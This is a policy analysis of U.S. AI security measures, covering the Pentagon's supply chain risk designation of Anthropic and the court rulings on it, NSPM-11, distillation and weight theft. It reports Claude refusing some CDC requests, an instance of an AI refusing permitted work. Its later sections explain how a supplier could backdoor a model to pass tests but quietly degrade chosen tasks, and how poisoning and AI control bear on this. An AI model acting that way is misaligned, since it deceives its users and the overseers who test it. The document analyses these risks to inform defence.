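The Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, which took effect in April 2025, restricts deals that would let countries of concern, such as China, Russia and Iran, or people and companies tied to them, access large amounts of Americans' personal data. The threshold is lower for more sensitive data: 100 people for human genomes, 10,000 for health or financial records, and 100,000 for many combinations of ordinary identifiers. American companies may not sell such data to these recipients, and they may hire a supplier tied to a country of concern only if they follow CISA's security requirements.

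The rule covers two kinds of government-related data in any amount: precise location data for listed sensitive sites, and personal data marketed as concerning current or recent government staff. The inspection plan is neither, and the rule also exempts the government's official business. It therefore wouldn't stop the official from pasting the plan into DeepSeek's app, though banning the app from government devices might.

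The rule does matter for models trained on personal data. In one of its examples, an American subsidiary of a company from a country of concern trains a chatbot on Americans' health records and sells access to its foreign parent. If the subsidiary knows or should know that the chatbot can reproduce the records, the rule prohibits the sale, even if the subsidiary never transfers the records themselves. The rule treats access to a model as access to the data it can reveal. GSA's drafts would avoid the problem earlier by keeping government data out of the training set.

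### National laboratory data and the Genesis Mission

The government wants AI companies to help build models with the national laboratories' data, so a ban on training would defeat the purpose of sharing it. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 with an executive order that requires the Energy Department to build a platform combining the laboratories' computers, scientific data and AI models. The next month the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

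The order requires common cybersecurity and data access standards for outside partners, vetting of their users, and compliance with rules on classified information, privacy and exports. It also calls for standard agreements on sharing data and models, and for policies on who owns the results. These are instructions to the Energy Department, so the protection depends on how the department writes and enforces the agreements. The GSA clause may not help, since a research partnership isn't a purchase through GSA. The department's own AI clause doesn't yet cover the laboratories' operating contracts.

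*A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the think tank CSIS, treats theft as the main risk of such partnerships. As the laboratories' own systems become harder to enter, spies have more reason to attack a partner that holds the same data with weaker security. Chinese-linked hackers have already used stolen access keys and cloud accounts in this way. Escalation is another risk, because an intruder looking for commercial AI secrets near a weapons laboratory could appear to be preparing an attack on nuclear systems.

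Corruption deserves as much attention as theft. CSIS describes a cycle in which AI helps design experiments, supercomputers run them as simulations, and the results train the next model. A false result that enters this cycle could influence the next experiments and the data they produce. The laboratories could sign each result when the simulation finishes and record which models were trained on it. If someone later discovered a fault in a result, the laboratories could then find and retrain the affected models.

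CSIS recommends requiring strict approval and identity checks for anyone who uses laboratory data, and keeping the most sensitive data at the laboratories. Los Alamos already runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its own Venado supercomputer, which fits the second recommendation. Running a model where the data is kept protects the data only if the company can't take away the logs, the fine-tuned weights or the results, and the agreement has to prohibit this.

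## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop two contractual limits on military use of its Claude models. In procurement law, a supply chain risk is the danger that someone could sabotage, subvert or manipulate a system through its supplier. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

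### From a contract to a ban

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users eventually allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a weapon could choose and attack targets by itself.

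In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

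On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is necessary. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

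The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page memorandum on the risk completed on 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth made the designation official on 3 March. The next morning, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Anthropic about a new contract.

### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth used two statutes, and challenges under them go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

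| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, "extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
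| What the law protects | National security systems | A wider range of information technology |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance | Required in advance, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Against the Pentagon, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September |

Both laws require the Pentagon to find in writing that it must exclude the supplier to reduce a supply chain risk to national security, and that it has no reasonable milder option. Under § 3252, the secretary must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive alternatives he considered and why they would not work, and the Pentagon's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

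The definitions matter most. "Any person" plainly includes an American company, although "adversary" is an odd word for a contractor with a Top Secret clearance. It is harder to tell what "otherwise manipulate" covers. If it covers any deliberate change that interferes with the customer's use, a supplier could meet the definition by openly adding a safety limit. If it is read in light of the words before it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", the supplier would need a hostile purpose.

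### The California ruling

Judge Lin ruled that the § 3252 designation was illegal on several independent grounds. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic also did not fit the statute's definition, which Lin read as aimed at "covert acts or hacks", not a company's open position on contract terms.

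Much of the evidence against the Pentagon's case came from its own documents. Michael's memorandum said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found no record of any supply chain concern about the company before 27 February. The Pentagon's notices to Congress did not discuss milder measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael instead of the under secretary for intelligence. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the NSA had begun deploying it. Lin thought none of this was consistent with a real fear of sabotage.

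The government also changed its argument during the case. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. A week later he no longer made that claim, and the government's lawyers argued instead that the company might deliver a poisoned new version. They conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than other "black box" models and that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

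Lin decided to set aside the designation and bar agencies from carrying out the government-wide ban. But she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier, and she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The § 4713 designation remained in force throughout. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend it. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court declined because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active conflict.

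In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk that the statute covers. He reasoned that Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, that those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users, and that a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation already under way. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work that the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

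The California court had closely examined two incidents of this kind and found little of substance in them. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that anyone at the agency thought the refusals were malicious. The other incident, as Michael described it, involved an Anthropic executive who questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a software company. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use. These facts can reasonably make a commander doubt whether Claude will do a task, but they are much weaker evidence that Anthropic would secretly alter Claude.

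The rulings also conflict on constitutional questions. Katsas held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on regulating AI. Lin found that the refusal alone would not have led to the ban, since the same restrictions had been in force for two years without complaint. The D.C. majority held that the Pentagon notified Anthropic promptly and then gave it a fair chance to respond. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it did not receive one determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March. Lin relied on an August decision in which the D.C. Circuit required the Pentagon to notify a company before labelling it a "Chinese military company", unless the Pentagon could show a specific need for urgency.

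Much of the disagreement is about how far courts should defer to the government on national security. Lin accepted that they owe it deference but wanted some concrete reason to expect sabotage. The majority wrote that the president and the secretary of war must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

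Judge Henderson dissented over the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that Anthropic "did fall within" the definition, but it almost certainly meant "did not", because arguing that Anthropic did would have supported the majority.

### After the rulings

The Pentagon may continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either with the same three judges or with the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive.

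That argument depends on the meaning of "manipulate". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's statements point to different threats. The criticism is reasonable, but the majority can answer that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after using "adversary" in the earlier law, and that judges should give effect to the difference. The change widens the group of people who can pose a risk, but it is weaker evidence about whether they need a hostile purpose.

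By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the conflict with the California ruling gives the judges another reason to take this one. The government had also appealed Lin's preliminary order of March, and both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The parties had announced no settlement by mid-November, when Clearinghouse still listed the D.C. case as ongoing.

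### What a supplier can do to a model in use

In his memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Whether a supplier can do this depends mainly on who controls the computers that run the model.

| What the supplier might do | Model on the supplier's own service | Claude on the Pentagon's systems |
|---|---|---|
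| Shape the model's behaviour in training | Yes | Yes, before delivery |
| Replace the model with a new version | Yes, at any time | Only after testing and approval by the Pentagon |
| Read users' requests | Often, depending on the contract | No |
| Alter the model or shut it off during use | Yes | No |
| Stop supplying new versions | Yes | Yes |

The last column reflects evidence that the government did not dispute in the California case. Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors and then has no access to it. The government version includes a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block requests. Anthropic also has no technical means of enforcing the contract's ban on autonomous warfare and cannot see what the Pentagon does with Claude.

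Michael also feared that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. A deployed model does not learn from new data unless someone trains it again. Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model to replace the old one. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before use, and a checksum can show any later change to the file.

The supplier's one good opportunity to tamper with such a model is therefore before delivery. It might plant a backdoor by training the model to perform normally in tests but give subtly worse answers when it detects a task involving an autonomous weapon. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that its tests would miss a planted vulnerability. Published research contains some, which strengthens the Pentagon's case. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, for example, auditors without inside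 knowledge missed a hidden loyalty.

The Pentagon could refuse new versions of a model and keep using one it trusts. This would protect it from new backdoors, but not from any already in the model. It would also leave the Pentagon behind the latest models, which would conflict with the 30-day target for new models in Hegseth's January strategy. NSPM-11 has since added a rule against outside modification.

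None of this protects an agency that uses Claude, or any other model, through the supplier's ordinary online service, where the supplier could do everything Michael feared. A sensible response to his memorandum would have been to check which Pentagon offices used such a service and move their important work to systems the government controls.

### Where the argument would stop

Without the remarks about arrogance and hostility, the Pentagon's argument is short:

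1. A supplier can change how its model behaves.
2. The supplier has objectives of its own, which may conflict with the military's.
3. The Pentagon might not notice the change.
4. The supplier is therefore a security risk.

All three statements are true of every company that trains a model. The second applies to them all because they have reputations, investors and other customers to protect, and decide in training what their models should refuse. On the third, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but the description fits Anthropic's competitors equally well. The argument would therefore exclude any company that the Pentagon chose to replace Anthropic. Lin made a similar point about ordinary software, since many defence suppliers could slip an unwanted function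 into an update.

To single out Anthropic, the Pentagon needs a further premise, that this supplier is more likely than others to tamper with its model secretly. Its main evidence is that Anthropic refused the contract term. Bayes' rule shows what that evidence is worth:

odds of tampering after a refusal = odds before × P(refuses openly | would tamper) / P(refuses openly | would not tamper).

An open refusal should increase suspicion only if companies that would tamper are more likely to refuse than companies that would not. They may be, because a company with no objection to autonomous weapons has no motive to interfere with them and would sign without hesitation. But a company that planned to interfere secretly would also do better to sign, since a public quarrel invites the Pentagon to inspect or remove its product. The Pentagon offered no evidence about which consideration is stronger.

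The majority seems to allow designation on this ground only when a supplier refuses to accept "all lawful uses" in its contract. This rule is clear, but what a supplier signs is a poor guide to whether it will tamper. The government made a similar point in California, where it argued that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights".

The scope of the ban also fits the stated fear badly. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the Justice Department assured the California court that the § 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. If the Pentagon really suspected that Anthropic would poison its model, this use should have been among the first it banned, because a flaw in the code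 could remain in a weapon or an intelligence system long after the contractor stopped using Claude.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, but the uncertainty is real. For example, a cloud company might bar customers from using its service to track journalists, while an agency believes the law allows the agency to track them. The company has a stated objective, can change its software and could hide the change, so only the secretary's judgement would separate it from Anthropic.

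### Dependable tools and stated limits

The Pentagon still has a serious complaint. Michael declared that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, it was a bad proposal. An officer whose base is under drone attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone, and can't base plans on a tool that might be unavailable for reasons the company decides that day. A contract can cause this uncertainty even if Anthropic can't enforce it, because a careful contractor may hesitate to break its terms.

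Thayer (2026), who filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. Another argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a president who misuses autonomous weapons but not the head of a software company. Amodei accepts part of this argument and has written that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

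These are good reasons not to buy Claude but weaker reasons to designate its maker a supply chain risk, because the Pentagon could have declined the contract and bought from a company that accepted its terms. The law journal blog Notice & Comment points out that the Pentagon chose a rarely used statute over those ordinary channels. The Pentagon replied in the California case that ordinary purchasing rules would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. This is its best practical argument, since a contractor could build Claude into a product without the Pentagon choosing it. But Michael's memorandum did not mention the problem, and the Pentagon could address it by requiring contractors to name the models they use and get approval for them. GSA's contract clause for civilian agencies, which provides for notice of changes and the power to suspend a model, shows what other milder measures might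 look like.

The designation also had consequences beyond ending a purchase. In its 2012 instructions for the predecessor of § 3252, the Pentagon described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Anthropic's supporters in the D.C. case included former military leaders and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. Rozenshtein, who considers the order on ideological bias probably constitutional, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

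The designation's worst effect on the integrity of government systems may be to discourage other suppliers from disclosing their models' limits. Agencies rely on developers to tell them what a model does badly and what it will refuse to do. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, which is the kind of warning a weapons buyer should want. Another company with the same doubts now has a reason to sign the contract without disclosing them.

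## The 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security

On 5 June 2026, while Anthropic's lawsuits were still before the courts, President Trump told national security agencies to make sure that no supplier could interfere with the AI they rely on. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the instruction, covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that uses national security systems or has a national security role. Its four pillars are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The first two concern putting commercial AI into use quickly and fitting it to its missions, and the other two concern integrity.

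### The ban on kill switches

Under the assurance pillar, agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, sums up this requirement as no "kill switches" in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, an assessment of the memorandum written with Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

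The rule is fairer than the supply chain designation because it depends on what a supplier can do. Nobody has to decide whether a company is hostile, and every supplier faces the same test.

Taken literally, though, the requirement excludes any supplier that runs a model on its own computers, because the supplier can always switch the model off. Forbidding this in a contract doesn't make it impossible, and contracts don't bind adversaries. The memorandum also allows "other means", which matter more than contracts. An agency can run the model on government computers, check the weights against a signed hash and test each new version before anyone uses it.

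Someone who plants a backdoor before delivery can degrade the system whenever they can put the trigger in its input. The pillar therefore covers backdoors, although the memorandum mentions neither backdoors nor data poisoning. But agencies can't ensure that a model has no backdoor, because no existing test can show that. The sensible reading is that they must reduce the risk as far as the tests allow. The memorandum leaves the question of how much testing is enough to later documents.

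The memorandum also doesn't specify which modifications are material. At least on timing, it is stricter than GSA's contract clause for civilian agencies, because a national security agency has to approve a material change in advance. GSA's clause lets suppliers report the change afterwards.

### Ideological bias and the definitions

The accountability pillar bars the national security agencies from developing or using American AI to censor free speech, "embed ideological bias" or conduct unlawful surveillance. OMB's memorandum M-26-04 exempts national security systems from its rules on bias. The pillar fills that gap only with a principle, because NSPM-11 doesn't define ideological bias, set a test for it or require suppliers to disclose anything. The wording also applies to agencies that embed bias on purpose, so bias that a foreign government planted in web text would have to count as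 a failure of assurance.

Three of the memorandum's definitions matter most here:

| Term | Meaning in NSPM-11 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI security | Protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems at every layer, from design through deployment | What counts as a loss of integrity |
| Steerability | The ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives | Whose objectives |
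| Controllability | The ability to monitor a system's operation and results and correct it when necessary | How anyone would notice a fault that looks like normal work |

A model with a secret loyalty would be highly steerable by someone other than its owner. The definition of AI security is usefully broad, since it includes data pipelines, labelling systems, chips and cloud services.

The memorandum orders a strategy to protect "America's most critical AI systems" without defining them, although it does define "AI incident response", a term its orders never use. The critical systems could be targeting systems, any model on a classified network, the unreleased models of private companies, or the AI that banks and electric utilities use. The secretaries of homeland security, energy and the Treasury all have a part in the strategy, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of more than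 weapons. Without a definition, an agency can't tell whether the strictest practices apply to an assistant that summarises reports, and can't budget for them. The simplest solution would be to classify systems by the damage they would do if corrupted.

### What the agencies had to deliver

The orders that bear most directly on integrity had deadlines of 90 or 120 days:

| Order | Responsible | Due in 2026 | Public result by early December |
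|---|---|---|---|
| Governance policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and OMB | 3 September | No published policy is apparent |
| Classified annex | Not stated | 3 September | Outsiders can't tell |
| Risk strategy with baseline security practices | Director of National Intelligence, Secretary of War and NSA director | 3 October | No published version is apparent |
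| Standard methods for testing AI | Secretary of War, through the NSA, and Director of National Intelligence | 3 October | Unclear, since some may be classified |
| Partnerships with AI companies | Secretaries of War and Energy, Director of National Intelligence and NSA director | 3 October | The NSA says it is working with AI companies |

The agencies could have finished the baseline practices and the testing methods on time without the public seeing either, because both go to White House officials for review before publication and the memorandum sets no publication date. The lack of public information about the governance policy is slightly stronger evidence of a missed deadline, because the memorandum says the two bodies must "issue" it within 90 days, but they could have issued it to agencies only. Suppliers without access to these documents can't design their products to meet them.

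The evidence for the partnerships is better. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the NSA had a key role in a new voluntary programme for testing models, though the agency's deputy director didn't name the companies taking part. On 8 December the NSA said it was collaborating with AI companies because foreign spies were targeting "their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). Neither article says whether the work began because of NSPM-11.

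The December statement also responded to criticism. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), a Reuters story, describes reports that the NSA was considering limits on AI research into cryptography. These could include requiring security clearances for researchers and letting the agency see important findings first. AI companies had reportedly paused such research under NSA pressure. The memorandum limits its partnerships to "willing" companies, and a company may be less willing to show its models to an agency that might restrict its research.

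If the baseline practices do appear, the government will be able to enforce them, unlike the NSA's voluntary guidance sheets. A companion directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*, sets out the NSA director's role as "National Manager" for the cybersecurity of national security systems. According to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*, the director can issue emergency directives across the government.

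### Ending contracts for a "pattern of conduct"

NSPM-11 requires agency heads, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars, including subcontractors. They can end a contract for default, in which case the contractor is at fault and may have to pay the extra cost of a replacement, or for convenience, which requires no fault. They may grant exceptions of up to a year but must report each one to the White House within 30 days. The memorandum sets no deadline for the termination requirement, although Small Wars Journal (2026) lists it among the 90-day orders.

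The memorandum doesn't say that the rule is aimed at companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology, although CFR's introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's assessments describes it that way. The pillars mostly tell agencies what to do, so it's hard to know how a company would violate them. The rule would presumably cover a supplier that kept a remote off switch after an agency told it to remove the switch. It is less clear whether the rule would cover a supplier that insisted on a contract term against autonomous weapons, since the term alone gives the supplier no technical power to stop anyone. The word "repeatedly" suggests that one refusal isn't enough, but the memorandum sets no number and requires no warning or hearing.

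The rule is still milder than the designation of Anthropic, because it lets the government stop buying from a company without calling it a danger. The rule also covers subcontractors, and the need to reach them was the Pentagon's best practical reason for not using ordinary purchasing rules.

The memorandum's main drawback is that it may discourage honest reporting. Suppose a supplier twice discovers and reports that an employee changed a government model without approval. The supplier has now documented a pattern of conduct against itself, while a competitor that never checked has nothing to report. Agencies should promise not to count prompt reports towards a pattern.

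### Fast adoption and careful testing

The adoption pillar calls for the most advanced models to reach national security staff "without delay", and the assurance pillar calls for rigorous testing. Nguyen thinks the administration treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements rather than a trade-off. The text supports this reading, but the schedule favours speed. By 3 October, agencies had to update their buying procedures so that they could adopt new models quickly. The standard testing methods were due for review the same day, so agencies had to write the procedures before they could know what the tests would require.

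The number of models makes this harder. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum. If each company released a new version every two months, the Pentagon would receive 48 versions a year. If testing each one took 30 days, it would be testing about

48 × 30/365 ≈ 4

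versions at any time, all year round. Having several suppliers does help security, because an agency that distrusts one model can switch to another, but it also multiplies the testing.

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. A week after the memorandum came out, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgement. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging technology, considers an update sensible because the technology has changed so much, though he adds that its merits depend on what it contains.

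The memorandum also required the agencies to start exchanges by 3 October for sharing data and models across separate secure networks. Sharing saves work and can improve models that would otherwise learn from only one agency's data. But one poisoned dataset could reach many agencies at once, so this order may matter more for integrity than others that get more attention. The memorandum doesn't require provenance records for shared data and models, so the baseline practices should require them.

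### What the memorandum replaced

NSPM-11 rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024, and the guidance that went with it. The White House says the old memorandum burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors.

Horowitz sees more continuity than change in the memorandum, especially in its emphasis on human responsibility. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, told Breaking Defense that he didn't see "a dramatic break" and that the memorandum stresses the right things about testing. Nguyen identifies one real difference. Biden's approach sent frontier models to NIST, a civilian body, for voluntary testing, while Trump's memorandum brings testing into the national security agencies and makes assurance a term of the contract.

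This could make the tests tougher, since those agencies know more about foreign spies and can examine models on classified tasks. But the memorandum doesn't mention CAISI, which has published the most detailed government tests of Chinese models. The agencies could repeat CAISI's work, and outsiders will probably see fewer of the results.

The strongest criticism of NSPM-11 is that it provides no framework like the one that accompanied Biden's memorandum. That public document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), prohibited some uses of AI, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, makes this objection in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).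 EPIC also points out that NSPM-11 refers to the rights of American "citizens", although the Constitution also protects noncitizens in the country.

EPIC published its criticism four days after the memorandum, and the governance policy due in September could answer much of it. The policy is supposed to follow OMB's rules for civilian agencies as closely as appropriate, and those rules include minimum practices for high-impact AI. But until a policy is public, EPIC's objection stands, and it applies to integrity as well as civil liberties, because people outside the government cannot check whether the minimum standard addresses poisoned data.

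Horowitz welcomes the memorandum's language on accountability but questions whether people will believe that this White House will apply it, given its broad view of presidential power. He wants Congress to keep watching how the agencies use AI.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was much broader than NSPM-11, with pillars on innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy. It made recommendations, whereas NSPM-11 gives orders with deadlines. But the plan was more specific about integrity in places. It explicitly warned about data poisoning and called for AI used in safety-critical and homeland security work to be able to detect such attacks. The agencies writing the baseline practices could start from that passage.

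### Stolen weights and distilled models

The memorandum's partnerships are meant to help companies protect their most advanced technology, "including from malicious distillation attacks". In distillation, a rival acquires an American model's abilities by training its own model on the American model's answers. The other main way to acquire them is to steal the weights, which gives the rival an exact copy.

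A distiller sends a large number of questions to the original model, called the teacher, and records the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to make those answers more probable. If xᵢ is a question, yᵢ the teacher's answer and θ the student's weights, training adjusts θ to reduce

L(θ) = −(1/N) × Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where p_θ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's answer and N is the number of questions. The student never sees the teacher's weights and usually copies only some of its abilities. But it's cheap. At $15 per million tokens, a typical price for a strong model in 2025, a billion tokens of answers cost $15,000. Developers also distil their own large models into smaller ones, which is entirely legitimate.

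In their September advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describe how the six Chinese companies they accuse hid their requests. The companies spread the requests over several cloud providers and resellers, shared premium subscriptions among teams, and used grey-market intermediaries called "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

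Some of the advisory's details are unreliable. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. The error doesn't disprove the accusation, which covers many other models and a longer period.

Distillation and theft are breaches of confidentiality, but they can lead to attacks on integrity. An attacker with a stolen copy of the weights can search for inputs that make the model misbehave, as often as they like and without the supplier noticing. A distilled copy is less useful for this search because it may not share the original's weaknesses. A thief who can write to the developer's storage as well as read it could also replace the weights file.

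One defence the advisory recommends is to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that their training data is less useful, but this carries risks. The warning signs of distillation include unusually heavy use and new accounts that immediately reach their limits. An agency that starts using an online model for a large automated task could show both signs. If the supplier then altered its responses, it would be secretly degrading a government system, which NSPM-11 forbids. Agencies should make suppliers agree never to do this to federal accounts. The altered answers might also reach American companies, since many of them run Chinese models that learned from American ones.

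For stolen weights, the usual yardstick is the framework that RAND published in 2024. It has five security levels, each defined by the attacker that a developer should be able to stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
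| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND judged that companies could not reach SL5 without help from the national security agencies. The partnerships in NSPM-11 could provide some of that help, since they may include vetting staff, sharing intelligence about threats and protecting data centres. But the memorandum sets no target level for companies, which leaves no standard for judging whether a partnership has succeeded. Higher levels would also protect a model's integrity to some extent, because fewer people could access the weights. They would not stop a developer from collecting poisoned text from the web, and they would do little to prevent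 distillation, which requires only the answers that any customer can buy.

### Proposals that go further

Some recommendations in the IAPS report on AI integrity need no new law. For example, the report proposes exercises in which security companies would try to poison frontier models, and NSPM-11 already allows joint exercises of this kind. These would show how many poisoned documents it takes to create a useful backdoor. Training a frontier model from scratch for each attempt would cost far too much, but testers could add poisoned data during later training of an existing model. Developers have the most reason to object, because they would have to reveal how their filters work. The government could let them run the exercises on their own premises and publish only the totals.

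The report also recommends AI control to block harmful actions by models with backdoors that testing has missed. Control takes computing power and staff time on every task, and officials who want quick results will see it as one of the "unnecessary barriers" they are supposed to remove under the adoption pillar. It makes sense to start with models that write code for sensitive systems. The report's third idea, procurement rules that require neutrality, would add little now. OMB has already adopted such rules for civilian agencies, and industry objected so strongly to GSA's version that GSA dropped most of it.

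Designating AI as critical infrastructure would make one federal agency responsible for helping to secure the whole industry, including companies with no defence contracts. The designation itself would cost little, but companies would face larger costs if it required them to report incidents, and small developers would have the strongest grounds for complaint. Opponents could also argue that the designation duplicates existing arrangements, since information technology has long been one of the government's critical infrastructure sectors. This objection is persuasive unless the government first decides which AI systems to cover, which NSPM-11 has not done. Covering every chatbot would leave CISA with too few staff to protect the systems that matter.

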